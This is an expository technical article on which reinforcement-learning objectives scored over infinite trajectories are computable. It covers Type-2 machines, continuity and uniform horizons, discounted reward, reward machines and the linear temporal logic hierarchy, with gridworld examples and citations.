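# Reinforcement-learning objectives on infinite trajectories: which are computable, and what that means for specifying reward

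## Scoring a whole trajectory instead of a single step

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying things out in an environment and observing what happens. Someone has to specify what counts as acting well, and that specification is the objective. Most practitioners write it as a reward, a number for each step, which the agent tries to accumulate. A more general approach gives a single score to the whole endless sequence of events. Step-by-step reward is one of many ways to produce that score. For some objectives of this kind, no program that reads the events in order can compute the score, even approximately. Working out which objectives these are, and whether an agent can still pursue them, draws on the theory of computation and game theory as much as on machine learning.

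### Agents, environments and policies

The standard picture comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the environment's current state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. This restricts what goes into a state more than it restricts the environment, since a state must include every aspect of the past that affects the future.

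The textbook's MDP includes rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, leave them out so that one environment can be used with many objectives. Their MDP consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and an initial state s₀.

*On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) gives the example of a robot that starts in the upper left corner of a small grid of tiles. One tile holds a flag, which is the goal, and some tiles are water. At each step the robot stays put or tries to move to a neighbouring tile. When it tries to move, it has a 0.1 probability of slipping in one of the compass directions. The tiles are the states, moving and staying put are the actions, and the slipping determines the transition probabilities. The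 starting tile can also serve as the robot's base.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its general form, it takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each action. Many policies use only the current state ("on this tile, go right"), which is usually enough for ordinary rewards. It isn't enough when the objective depends on the past. For example, a robot that must walk back the way it came has to remember its route.

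A policy that runs forever in an MDP produces a trajectory, an infinite sequence of state-action pairs (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. The first n steps are its prefix of length n. Transitions and policies can both be random, so a policy in a given environment usually has more than one possible trajectory and produces a probability distribution over them.

### A number for every trajectory

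An objective, in the definition that Yang and colleagues use, is a bounded measurable function

κ : (S × A)^ω → ℝ,

where the ω marks infinite sequences. *Bounded* and *measurable* are technical conditions, but every word in the definition has work to do.

The score is a function of the trajectory, so it depends only on what happened. Two robots that go through the same states and actions get the same score, even if one was very lucky to do so.

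The score is a real number, so it can express degrees of success. An earlier paper, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), describes an objective more loosely, as a specification of which trajectories are desirable. The newer definition still covers yes-or-no goals, with a score of 1 for a trajectory that meets the goal and 0 for one that does not. The expected score is then the probability of success.

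Measurability is what makes it possible to take that expectation. An MDP and a policy π directly supply probabilities only for prefixes. The chance that a trajectory begins s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ is

π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁),

and longer prefixes just add factors. Give this probability to the set of all trajectories that share the prefix. There is then exactly one way to extend the probabilities to all the sets that one can build from these by taking complements and countable unions, which mathematicians call Borel sets. A function is measurable if, for every number c, the trajectories that score above c form a Borel set. "Reach the goal" passes because it is the union, over all n, of the sets "on the goal tile at step n". "Keep returning to base" needs two layers: for every n there is a later step at which the robot is at base. Functions that fail the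 condition exist, but they are contrived.

Bounding the score keeps its expectation finite. Suppose instead that a robot has a 1/2 chance of reaching the goal at each step, and scores 2ⁿ if it first gets there at step n. Each n contributes 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 to the expected score, so the total is infinite. The total is also infinite for a robot that waits one step before starting, so the expected score can't rank the two. Discounted reward avoids this problem because, if each reward is between −R and R and the discount factor is γ, the score stays within R/(1 − γ) of zero.

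The value of a policy is the expected score of the trajectories it produces in a given environment. The optimal value is the supremum over all policies, that is, the lowest number that no policy's value exceeds. The definition uses a supremum because some objectives have no best policy, only policies whose values get arbitrarily close to the optimal value. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the optimal value.

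### Why infinite trajectories are the natural thing to score

Goals that look different are functions of the same type. In the table, r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards along the trajectory.

| Objective | Score of a trajectory |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1 |
| Average reward | long-run level of (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n |
| Reach the goal | 1 if the robot is on the goal tile at some step, otherwise 0 |
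| Never touch water | 1 if the robot is on a water tile at no step, otherwise 0 |
| Keep returning to base | 1 if the robot is at base at infinitely many steps, otherwise 0 |

The five rows come from separate traditions. Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, trace the discounted score to Shapley and the average to Gillette, who were both studying games, and note that economists use both scores. The other three rows are standard in logic and the verification of computer systems. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) lists them as reachability, safety and Büchi objectives, each of which is a set of winning infinite plays. Gimbert and Kelmendi define a payoff as a bounded Borel-measurable function on infinite plays, which is what Yang and colleagues call an objective. Because all five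 scores are functions of this type, the same definition of value applies to each, and so does the same test of whether a program can compute the score.

The running average of a reward sequence may have no limit. For example, if a sequence has a single 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, its running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Gimbert and Kelmendi score such a sequence by the upper end of the swing (the limit superior), while *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) uses the lower end (the limit inferior) because the plain limit may not exist. Reinforcement-learning texts often avoid the problem by averaging over trajectories before taking the limit. Yang points out that the result is then a property of the policy in its environment, and individual trajectories have no score. To score them, Yang averages the running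 averages. This works for the trajectories that a finite Markov chain typically produces, but on the doubling sequence it only makes the swing smaller. "Average reward" therefore refers to several objectives that agree in ordinary cases but can differ on trajectories whose running average does not converge.

A second reason to use infinite trajectories is that many tasks have no known last step. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) lists inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as tasks where nobody can reset the environment. One can impose a cut-off, but it then becomes part of the goal, so a robot that takes 16 careful steps around the water fails if the limit is 15.

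Wan and colleagues also have experimental evidence that ending episodes changes what agents learn. They took standard simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk, and trained the same algorithms on two versions. In the usual version, a fall ends the episode and later rewards do not count. In the continuing version, a fall subtracts 10 points and the robot continues from a starting position. When tested on the continuing tasks, the agents trained on them did better, by seeking higher rewards and accepting more frequent resets. Agents can be expected to do best on the task they trained for, but the result shows that the two versions are different objectives, even though they give the same rewards for walking. Tasks that finish can also be treated as endless, by having them enter a final state and stay there.

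The third reason is that some goals have no obvious per-step form. One example is "reach the goal, then retrace your steps", which is easy to state as a function of the trajectory. Yang gives a short program that checks it over a finite stretch of trajectory by recording each tile until the robot arrives, then comparing the tiles after arrival with the record in reverse order. On any given tile, a step to the left may be correct after one outward journey and wrong after another, so a reward that depends only on the current tile and action cannot distinguish the two cases. Adding the outward journey to the state would distinguish them, but the environment would then have infinitely many states, because the journey can be arbitrarily long. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "eventually p" and "always p", cannot express the goal either, because it cannot store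 the path.

Yang defines several goals on the grid in this way. The basic one is to reach the flag and never step on water. It also comes in two versions with deadlines, one fixed at 15 steps and one drawn afresh from a geometric distribution with a mean of 15. The retracing goal has a version with a deadline of 30 steps and another in which the robot must repeat the round trip forever. The random deadline makes use of real-valued scores, because a trajectory's score is the probability that the deadline has not yet passed when the robot arrives. A robot that reaches the flag at step n without stepping on water scores (14/15)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls from 1 at step 1 to about 0.38 at step 15.

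Decision theory also offers an argument for averaging a single number. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 to trajectories. Suppose someone has preferences between lotteries over a finite set of trajectories. Each trajectory can be given a real-number score so that expected scores rank the lotteries in that person's order of preference if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms of rationality.

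This form cannot express preferences that break the axioms, or some goals that are not about what happened. For example, someone may want the robot to reach the flag with probability at least 0.95 and be indifferent to anything higher. But if success scores more than failure, a 0.99 chance of success always scores higher than a 0.95 chance. The form also cannot express a goal about what the agent could have done, since a trajectory contains only what it did. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such goals are unreasonable or the axioms wrongly exclude them.

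### Taking an objective from one environment to another

A function on (S × A)^ω is defined only for one particular set of states and actions. A score written for the tiles of a small grid is undefined on a larger one, although "reach the goal" surely means the same thing on both. Yang and colleagues separate the goal from the grid with a labelling function L, which maps each state-action pair to a feature from some set F. A second function, ξ : F^ω → ℝ, scores sequences of features and can be reused on other grids. A trajectory's score is the value of ξ on the sequence obtained by applying L at every step.

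In the gridworld, a feature can record whether the tile is the goal and whether it is water. One of Yang's grids has water at (1, 0) and (2, 0) and the flag at (3, 0), and the labelling function is little more than that list. On a different map, only the list changes. Discounted reward has the same form. Its features are numbers, ξ is their discounted sum, and the labelling function is what practitioners call the reward function. Gimbert and Kelmendi use the same construction in game theory, where features are called colours.

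The choice of features limits what ξ can score. If the only features are "goal" and "water", every dry tile other than the flag has the same values, so ξ cannot depend on whether the agent retraces its path. Scoring that requires features that identify individual tiles, which makes the objective more specific to the map.

### Three different problems

With the objective, the environment and the policy kept apart, it is possible to ask separately what a computer can do with each.

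To compute the score of a trajectory, a program must read it step by step and produce the score to any desired precision after finitely many steps. This is a problem for "reach the goal" because a robot that has not arrived after a million steps may still end up with a score of 0 or 1.

A policy's value can be easy to compute even when a trajectory's score is hard to compute. The program computing the value takes a description of the environment and the policy as input, rather than a trajectory. Suppose the robot starts one tile from the flag and tries to move onto it at every step, and assume for simplicity that a slip leaves it where it was. It fails n times in a row with probability 0.1ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the value of this policy for "reach the goal" is exactly 1. Yet no program can be sure of the score of a trajectory on which the robot has not yet reached the flag.

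An algorithm that can evaluate any one policy may still be unable to find one that is close to the best, because there are infinitely many policies that use the history and it cannot try them all. The difficulty also depends on whether the algorithm knows the transition probabilities. If it does, the problem is one of planning. If it does not, the agent has to estimate them by acting, and after any finite number of attempts its estimates will be slightly off. For some objectives a small error in the estimates leads to only a small error in a policy's value, but for others it can determine whether the policy succeeds or fails.

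## Computing with infinite inputs and real numbers: the theory up to 2000

To score an infinite trajectory, a program must read an infinite input and return a real number, which may have infinitely many digits. The ordinary theory of computation allows for neither, since its machines read a finite string, halt, and output a finite string. Mathematicians extended the theory to infinite inputs and outputs during the twentieth century, and reinforcement-learning researchers later adopted their definitions almost unchanged.

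### From digits to approximations

*Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) traces the idea of computing a real number to Émile Borel, who around 1912 called a number computable if one can obtain, for any n, a rational number within 1/n of it. Borel did not say precisely what "obtain" meant. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) gave a precise account by describing a machine that starts with a blank tape and prints the binary digits of a number one after another. To succeed, the machine must run forever and print infinitely many digits.

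Turing was more cautious about functions of real numbers, because "there is no general method of describing a real number". The 1936 paper therefore defines functions only on computable numbers. Such a function takes a description of a machine that prints one number and returns a description of a machine that prints another.

A year later, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem. A Correction*, Turing showed that digits are an awkward way to output a real number. Running any machine M defines a sequence of rational numbers. The n-th number is 1/2 if M has printed no 0 by step n, and 1/2 − 2⁻ᵐ⁻³ if M first printed a 0 at some step m ≤ n. The sequence is easy to compute, and its n-th term is within 2⁻ⁿ of the limit. But the first binary digit of the limit (writing 1/2 as 0.1000…) is 0 if M ever prints a 0, and 1 if it never does. A general method for turning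 good approximations into digits would therefore decide whether any machine ever prints a 0, and Turing had already proved that no method can do that.

Turing's remedy was a notation, borrowed from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, in which the r-th digit either adds or subtracts (2/3)ʳ. The later terms can together add or subtract up to twice as much as the r-th, so a machine can print a digit early and still correct the total with later digits.

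The change of notation does not affect which numbers are computable. As Avigad and Brattka explain, a program can contain the finite binary expansion of a number such as 1/2, and for any other number, sufficiently good approximations eventually determine each digit. Whoever writes the program must know in advance which case applies. But an objective needs one program that scores every trajectory, so the notation does affect which objectives are computable.

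Turing intended to develop a full theory of real functions but left it to others. Ernst Specker, Andrzej Grzegorczyk, Daniel Lacombe, Andrei Markov and their successors developed it from the late 1940s on. Christoph Kreitz and Klaus Weihrauch later organised it around how to write infinite objects down. Yang and colleagues take their definitions from Weihrauch's textbook, *Computable Analysis* (2000).

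### Machines that never halt

In ordinary computability theory, finite words name other finite objects, such as fractions or graphs. Weihrauch's chapter *Computability on the Cantor Space* extends the theory to infinite words, using Type-2 machines. A Type-2 machine has one or more read-only input tapes, some work tapes, and an output tape. Each input tape holds an infinite word. The machine runs forever, reading more input and printing more output. At any moment it has read only finitely many symbols, and it can never erase a symbol it has printed.

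A representation of a set M is a function from some of these infinite strings onto M. A string that the function maps to an object is called a name of that object. Every object has at least one name and may have many, and some strings name nothing. Given representations of M and N, a function f from M to N is computable if a Type-2 machine turns every name of x into a name of f(x).

Trajectories are already infinite strings, so each can serve as its own name. Real numbers leave more choice. The standard choice is the fast-converging Cauchy representation, in which a name for x is a sequence of rational numbers q₀, q₁, q₂, … such that

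|x − qₙ| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ for every n.

The guaranteed rate is essential. If the sequence only had to converge eventually, its first million terms could be anything, and a reader could learn nothing about x from them. Yang notes that the arithmetic operations, exponentials, logarithms, sines, absolute values, minima and maxima are all computable under this representation.

An objective is computable if some Type-2 machine, given any trajectory, prints a fast-converging Cauchy name for the trajectory's score. Equivalently, some ordinary program takes any trajectory and a number n and returns, after finitely many steps, a rational number within 2⁻ⁿ of the score. Running that program for n = 0, 1, 2, … produces the name.

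### One score in two notations

A small example shows how much depends on the output. Suppose that the reward at each step is 0, 1 or 2, and that the rewards w₀, w₁, w₂, … earn the score

w₀/2 + w₁/4 + w₂/8 + …

This is discounted reward with a discount factor of 1/2, scaled down by half. If every reward is 1, the score is exactly 1.

No machine can print the score in ordinary binary for every trajectory. After n rewards of 1, the total so far is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. If all later rewards are 0, that is the final score, and its expansion must begin "0." because it is less than 1. If all later rewards are 2, they add 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, so the final score is 1 + 2⁻ⁿ and its expansion must begin "1." A machine that prints either beginning after reading n rewards can't change it, so it will be wrong on one of these continuations. This holds for every n, so a machine that makes no mistakes on other trajectories never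 prints anything when every reward is 1, even though 0.111… and 1.000… would both be correct.

Approximations avoid this difficulty. Let s be the total after n rewards. The final score lies between s and s + 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, so the midpoint s + 2⁻ⁿ is off by at most 2⁻ⁿ. Printing the midpoints in order therefore gives a fast-converging Cauchy name. When every reward is 1, every midpoint is exactly 1.

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, describes the same obstacle in the arithmetic a theoretical agent needs to compare actions. When a program adds 0.01010… to 0.00101… in binary, the first digit of the sum after the point may never be decided. Katayama allows −1 as a digit alongside 0 and 1. This makes the machine in the reward example almost trivial. It prints "1." and then, for each reward, the reward minus 1. Rewards of 1 give 1.000…, and if a later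 reward is 0, the digit −1 brings the total below 1.

### What no notation can do

Other difficulties remain under every notation. Yang cites a theorem from Weihrauch's textbook that no representation of the real numbers lets a machine compute whether two numbers are equal, or whether one is less than or equal to the other.

A counting argument shows why no machine can decide whether two real numbers are equal from their names. If a machine could, then given the same name of x on both tapes, it would print "yes" after reading some finite string u from the start of each. It would also print "yes" if the second name were replaced by any other name beginning with u, because it would read the same symbols. Every name beginning with u would therefore have to be a name of x. Each real number would then have a finite string of its own, which is impossible because there are only countably many finite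 strings and uncountably many real numbers. No machine can decide whether x ≤ y either, since it could then test both x ≤ y and y ≤ x and so decide equality.

Borel had already noticed in 1912 that if two numbers differ, precise enough approximations will show which is greater, but if they are equal, the approximations go on agreeing and the comparison never ends.

A program can nevertheless compute the greater of two values, since the maximum of two good approximations is a good approximation to the maximum. But it can't always tell which value is greater, and Katayama points out that an agent must know this to pick the best action. The program can still find a nearly best action. If it approximates each action's value to within ε/2 and picks the action with the higher approximation, its value is within ε of the best.

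The restriction also affects objectives with sharp thresholds. Suppose an objective gives 1 to trajectories whose total in the reward example is at least 1, and 0 to all others. When every reward is 1, the right answer is 1, but a program cannot rule out, at any finite step, a later run of 0s that would leave the total just short of 1.

### Why a computable objective must be continuous

An objective is continuous if a long enough prefix of a trajectory determines the trajectory's score to any desired precision. Every computable objective is continuous because a machine prints each approximation of the score after reading only finitely many steps.

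Take a trajectory w and a precision ε, and choose n so that 2 × 2⁻ⁿ ≤ ε. Suppose the machine has read only the first m steps of w when it prints qₙ. On any other trajectory w′ with the same first m steps, the machine behaves the same way up to that point, so it prints the same qₙ. The scores of w and w′ are both within 2⁻ⁿ of qₙ, so they are within ε of each other.

"Reach the goal" fails this test on any trajectory that never reaches the goal, because after any prefix the robot could still reach it.

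The proof does not limit what the machine can compute between reading one input symbol and the next. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, note that the functions a machine computes remain continuous even if it can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. So the machine cannot compute a discontinuous objective, because it lacks information about the future, and a faster or more powerful computer would not help.

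Continuity alone does not make an objective computable. If we number all Turing machines 0, 1, 2, … and change the reward example so that the reward at step i counts only if machine i eventually halts, the objective is still continuous, because later rewards still matter less and less. But a trajectory whose only reward is a 1 at step i now scores 2⁻ⁱ⁻¹ if machine i halts and 0 if it does not. A program that could approximate this score closely enough could decide whether any given machine halts. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. A long enough prefix of the trajectory still contains all the information needed for a good approximation, but no program can always compute that approximation from the prefix.

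### One horizon for every trajectory

The number m in the proof depends on the trajectory. A planner or learner needs a horizon H that depends only on the precision ε. If two trajectories agree for the first H steps, their scores must be within ε of each other. With finitely many states and actions, every computable objective has such a horizon for every ε.

To see why, fix n and call a prefix unfinished if the program, when computing qₙ, tries to read past the prefix's end. Suppose there were unfinished prefixes of every length. Only finitely many first steps are possible, so at least one begins infinitely many unfinished prefixes. Of the unfinished prefixes that begin with that step, infinitely many share the same second step, and so on. These steps form an infinite trajectory on which the program keeps reading and never returns qₙ. But a program for a computable objective must return qₙ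 on every trajectory, so there is some length H at which no prefix is unfinished.

In mathematical terms, the space of trajectories is compact. Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the Heine–Cantor theorem, by which every continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous. In the 1920s, Brouwer used a closely related principle, the fan theorem, to show that functions on the interval from 0 to 1 are uniformly continuous.

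A program can also find the horizon, given only ε and the program that computes the objective. Yang and colleagues give a search, which works as follows once the precision is set correctly:

1. Choose n so that 2 × 2⁻ⁿ ≤ ε, and set H = 1.
2. List every sequence of H state-action pairs.
3. Run the objective's program on each sequence, asking for qₙ.
4. If any run tries to read beyond step H, add 1 to H and return to step 2.
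5. If every run returns a number without doing so, output H.

The published pseudocode sets n to log₂ ε, rounded up, which is negative or zero for the small values of ε that matter, so Step 1 replaces that choice.

Each run must end, either by returning a number or by trying to read more input, because otherwise the program would run forever on every trajectory with that beginning. The search as a whole ends because of compactness. Its answer, H, is a valid horizon because any two trajectories that agree for H steps produce the same qₙ, which is within 2⁻ⁿ of both scores.

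In the reward example with ε = 0.01, the right choice is n = 8. The midpoint program reads eight rewards before it returns q₈, so every run fails until H = 8, when the search checks all 3⁸ = 6,561 reward sequences and stops. A larger problem, such as a grid with 20 tiles and five actions, has 100 state-action pairs and therefore 10¹⁶ sequences of eight steps. The search proves that a horizon can be found in principle, but for a particular objective, working one out by algebra is usually much easier.

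The argument can fail if infinitely many different rewards are possible. Suppose that rewards can be any whole number from 0 up, and call the first reward k. Let the objective be 1 if the reward k steps later is 0, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute this exactly by reading the first reward and then waiting k steps. But k has no upper limit, so no single horizon works for all reward sequences, and the search can't finish listing the sequences of length 1.

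Yang and colleagues apply the compactness argument to reusable objectives, which score sequences of features, but they don't require the set of features to be finite, as the argument needs. The argument still works in any one finite MDP, because the labelling function can produce only finitely many features there. However, the horizon may differ between environments, and in the address example it grows with the largest first reward available. An objective can still have a single horizon for each precision when there are infinitely many possible rewards. For example, discounted reward has one when rewards can be any fraction between 0 and 1, because everything after step H adds at most γ^H/(1 − γ).

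### Weaker grades of computability

When an objective is not computable, a program may still approach the score without being able to bound its error. The theory sorts such objectives into several grades by what the program prints as it reads the trajectory.

| Grade | What the program prints | What it establishes after a finite time |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Rationals, the n-th within 2⁻ⁿ of the score | The score to a known precision |
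| Computable from below | Rationals that never fall and converge to the score | A lower bound |
| Computable from above | Rationals that never rise and converge to the score | An upper bound |
| Limit-computable | Rationals that converge to the score, rising and falling on the way | No bound |

The objective that counts rewards only for halting machines is computable from below. At stage t, the program runs the first t machines for t steps each and adds up the rewards of those that have halted. This total never decreases, and it converges to the true score. However, the procedure gives no error bound, since a low-numbered machine may halt after an enormous time and add a large amount.

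On the trajectory where every reward is 1, these totals form a bounded rising sequence whose limit no program can compute. Turing remarked in 1936 that one cannot assume a sequence of this kind has a computable limit, and in 1949 Specker published a construction of one whose limit is not computable. Turing also observed that the limit is computable if some computable function gives, for each ε, a point after which the terms stay within ε of one another.

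If an objective is computable from below and from above, it is computable. A program can run both approximations until they differ by at most 2⁻ⁿ, then return either one.

Yes-or-no goals illustrate the grades. A program for "reach the flag" can print 0 until the robot arrives and 1 from then on, so it approximates the score from below and can confirm success but never failure. A program for "never touch water" prints 1 unless the robot touches water and 0 from then on, so it approximates the score from above and can confirm only failure. For "reach the flag and never touch water", the output may have to rise to 1 when the robot arrives and fall back to 0 if it later touches water, so the score is only limit-computable. "Keep returning to base" is harder still and requires one limit inside another.

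Katayama warns against confusing limit-computability with computing a number digit by digit, where every printed digit is final. A program that only converges in the limit may print a million wrong answers first, and nothing in its output shows when the answers become right.

### Giving the machine the code instead of the tape

If a program generates the trajectory, the scoring machine could receive that program instead of the tape. This might make the problem easier, because even a short program determines the entire infinite trajectory, whereas a prefix of the tape does not determine the rest.

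"Reach the goal" remains uncomputable even when a trajectory is given as the code that generates it. Given any Turing machine M, one can write a program that runs M step by step, keeping the robot at base unless M halts and then sending it to the goal. The robot reaches the goal if and only if M halts, so a machine that could score trajectories from their code would solve the halting problem.

A much more general theorem covers all objectives with real-valued scores. According to *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021), Georg Kreisel, Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved it in 1957 for functions on sequences of natural numbers, and Grigori Ceitin independently proved it in 1962 for a wider class of spaces. For objectives, it means that if one machine can compute the score of every computable trajectory from any program that generates it, another can compute the same scores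 by reading the trajectories step by step. As Hoyrup and Rojas put it for yes-or-no properties, a machine with the program can do no better than run it. Avigad and Brattka call this a deep result, in contrast to the easy proof that machines reading a tape compute only continuous functions.

The code can make a difference for scores that are computable only from below. Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 that a machine can confirm some properties of infinite sequences from the code but not from the tape. Hoyrup and Rojas showed that the only useful information the code adds to the sequence itself is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence.

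An objective modelled on their examples shows how such a limit can help. A number counts as simple here if some program less than half its length can print it, with both lengths measured in bits. Most numbers are not simple, because there are too few short programs. A trajectory scores 1 if the robot never reaches the flag or first reaches it at a step whose number is simple. Otherwise it scores 0.

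Suppose the machine is given a number k such that some program of at most k bits generates the trajectory. If the robot first arrives at step n, then a slightly longer program can print n by running the first one and counting. So once the robot has stayed away for long enough, the step number of any later first arrival must be simple, and the machine can safely print 1. If the robot arrives before that, the machine searches for a short program that prints n and prints 1 if it finds one. A machine that has only the tape can never safely print 1 while the robot stays away, because the first arrival could still come at a step whose number is not simple. Probably no one would want a robot to pursue this objective, but it shows a limit to the theorem.

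Restricting attention to trajectories that a program can generate also has a drawback. Avigad and Brattka describe a function, due to Oliver Aberth, that a machine can compute from the code of any computable real number but that cannot be extended to a continuous function on all the reals. Its graph has steeper and steeper peaks that crowd towards a noncomputable number. Similarly, an objective that only has to work on computable trajectories may have no single horizon, because the compactness argument builds a trajectory one step at a time, and there may be no program that generates the result.

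In a random environment, there is also usually no generating program to supply. A robot that keeps trying to move, with some chance of slipping each time, has probability 0 of following any particular infinite trajectory. There are only countably many programs, so the probability that some program generates the robot's trajectory is also 0.

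## Which objectives in use are computable

By about 2020, researchers in control theory, verification and reinforcement learning had proposed about a dozen kinds of objective, and two arguments settle whether nearly all of them are computable. The first shows that an objective is computable, usually by bounding how much the unread steps can change the score and checking that the bound shrinks towards zero as the program reads more steps. The second shows that an objective is not computable by finding one trajectory at which it is discontinuous.

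### Finite and discounted sums

Finite-horizon reward is the sum of the rewards from the first H steps. A program can compute it exactly by reading those steps and adding up their rewards.

Discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, counts every step, but later steps count for less. If every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, the steps from H on can raise or lower the score by at most

r_max(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …) = r_max γ^H / (1 − γ).

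A program can compute the score to within 2⁻ⁿ by finding the first H at which this bound is 2⁻ⁿ or less and adding up the first H terms. If γ and the rewards are fractions, it can find H by repeated multiplication, without rounding.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a precision of 0.01, the required horizon is 66 steps for γ = 0.9 and 917 for γ = 0.99. No shorter horizon is enough, because the scores of two trajectories that agree for H steps differ by γ^H/(1 − γ) if one earns 0 on every later step and the other earns 1. Part of the increase from 66 to 917 comes from the scale of the scores, which can reach 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ puts both on a scale from 0 to 1 and reduces the horizons to 44 and 459.

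Yang and colleagues give the same proof, but their printed formula for H divides by log₂ γ rounded up to a whole number. For any γ between 1/2 and 1, log₂ γ is between −1 and 0 and rounds up to 0, so the formula divides by zero. Their sample program uses the same formula with a default γ of 0.9. The theorem still holds because the unrounded bound works for every γ below 1.

The same tail bound holds if the reward at step i counts only when Turing machine i halts, which makes the objective continuous but not computable. For γ = 0.9 the horizon is still at most 66 steps, and for that one precision a program could store in a table which of the 66 machines halt. But no single program can supply these answers for every precision. Yang gets a milder example by adding a noncomputable constant to a computable objective. This shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

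### Reward machines

A per-step reward cannot depend on earlier events unless the state records them. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can make such a reward fail even for a simple task. An agent must maximise its chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state, and it has two actions. The first always leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, but traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p. The agent should choose the second action, since the first never succeeds.

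Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and γ = 0.8. If p = 0.1, the second action is optimal for any r above 0.16. If p = 0.3, no value of r makes it optimal, because a trapped agent receives the penalty at every step, for a discounted total of r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. The second action's expected penalty is then 0.3 × 5r = 1.5r, compared with r for the first, so raising r only lowers the second action's value relative to the first.

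One bit of memory solves the problem, because the reward for the goal can then depend on whether the agent has already been in a bad state. A reward machine supplies this memory. Yang and colleagues, following a 2019 paper by Alberto Camacho and colleagues, define it as a finite automaton with a set of internal states, a starting state and a discount factor. At each step, the machine receives a list of the true propositions, such as "goal" or "water". The list and the current internal state determine the next internal state, and the reward depends on that transition. The score is the discounted sum of these rewards.

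A reward machine for "reach the flag without stepping on water" needs three internal states: still looking, arrived, and wet. It gives a reward of 1 for the transition from "still looking" to "arrived" and 0 for all other transitions. A robot that first reaches the flag at step k without touching water gets a discounted return of γᵏ.

Reward machines are computable for the same reason as discounted reward. The automaton is deterministic, so the first H lists determine the first H rewards, and the tail bound applies with r_max as the largest reward in the machine's table. The horizon is no longer than for ordinary discounted reward. It is shorter for the flag machine, which gives a reward only once. The unread steps can then add at most γ^H, so 44 steps are enough for γ = 0.9 and a precision of 0.01.

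Yang and colleagues note that their result also applies to reward machines whose rewards are random or depend on the environment's state. Researchers are still extending reward machines. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), for example, extends them to a logic for real-valued measurements.

### Linear temporal logic and its hierarchy

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four temporal operators:

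- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

A trajectory satisfies a formula, and so scores 1, if the formula holds at the trajectory's first step. F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

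Many standard reinforcement-learning tasks can be written as short formulas. Littman and colleagues express the task of getting a car to the top of a hill as F goal, keeping a pole balanced on a cart as G up, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there as F G up.

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) sorts such goals into classes. One way to describe the classes is by how many of a trajectory's prefixes must pass a chosen test, such as "the robot has just reached the flag".

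| Class | Which prefixes must pass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The prefix of one fixed length | X X drop (drop the part two steps from now) |
| Guarantee | At least one | F goal |
| Safety | All | G up |
| Obligation | A logical combination of guarantee and safety goals | F goal ∧ G ¬water |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many | G F base (keep returning to base) |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | F G up |
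| Reactivity | A logical combination of recurrence and persistence goals | G F base ∧ F G dry |

The finitary goals are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety goals. The obligation class contains the guarantee and safety classes, the recurrence and persistence classes each contain obligation, and the reactivity class contains all the others. Negation turns guarantee goals into safety goals and recurrence goals into persistence goals, and vice versa.

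A small change in wording can change an objective's class. "Reach the flag and never touch water" is an obligation, because the robot can still fail after it reaches the flag. "Do not touch water until you reach the flag", written ¬water U goal, is a guarantee, because the robot can no longer fail once it reaches the flag.

### Which temporal goals a program can score

A yes-or-no goal is computable if and only if it is finitary. A program that computes the score can approximate it to within 1/4, which is enough to tell 0 from 1. By the compactness argument, the program reads at most some fixed number of steps H before answering, on any trajectory, so the first H steps settle the goal. Conversely, if the first H steps always settle a goal, a program can store the answer for each of the finitely many prefixes of that length. So "reach the flag within 15 steps" is computable, but "reach the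 flag" is not, because no fixed number of steps always settles it.

Guarantee goals are computable from below, like "reach the flag", and safety goals are computable from above, like "never touch water".

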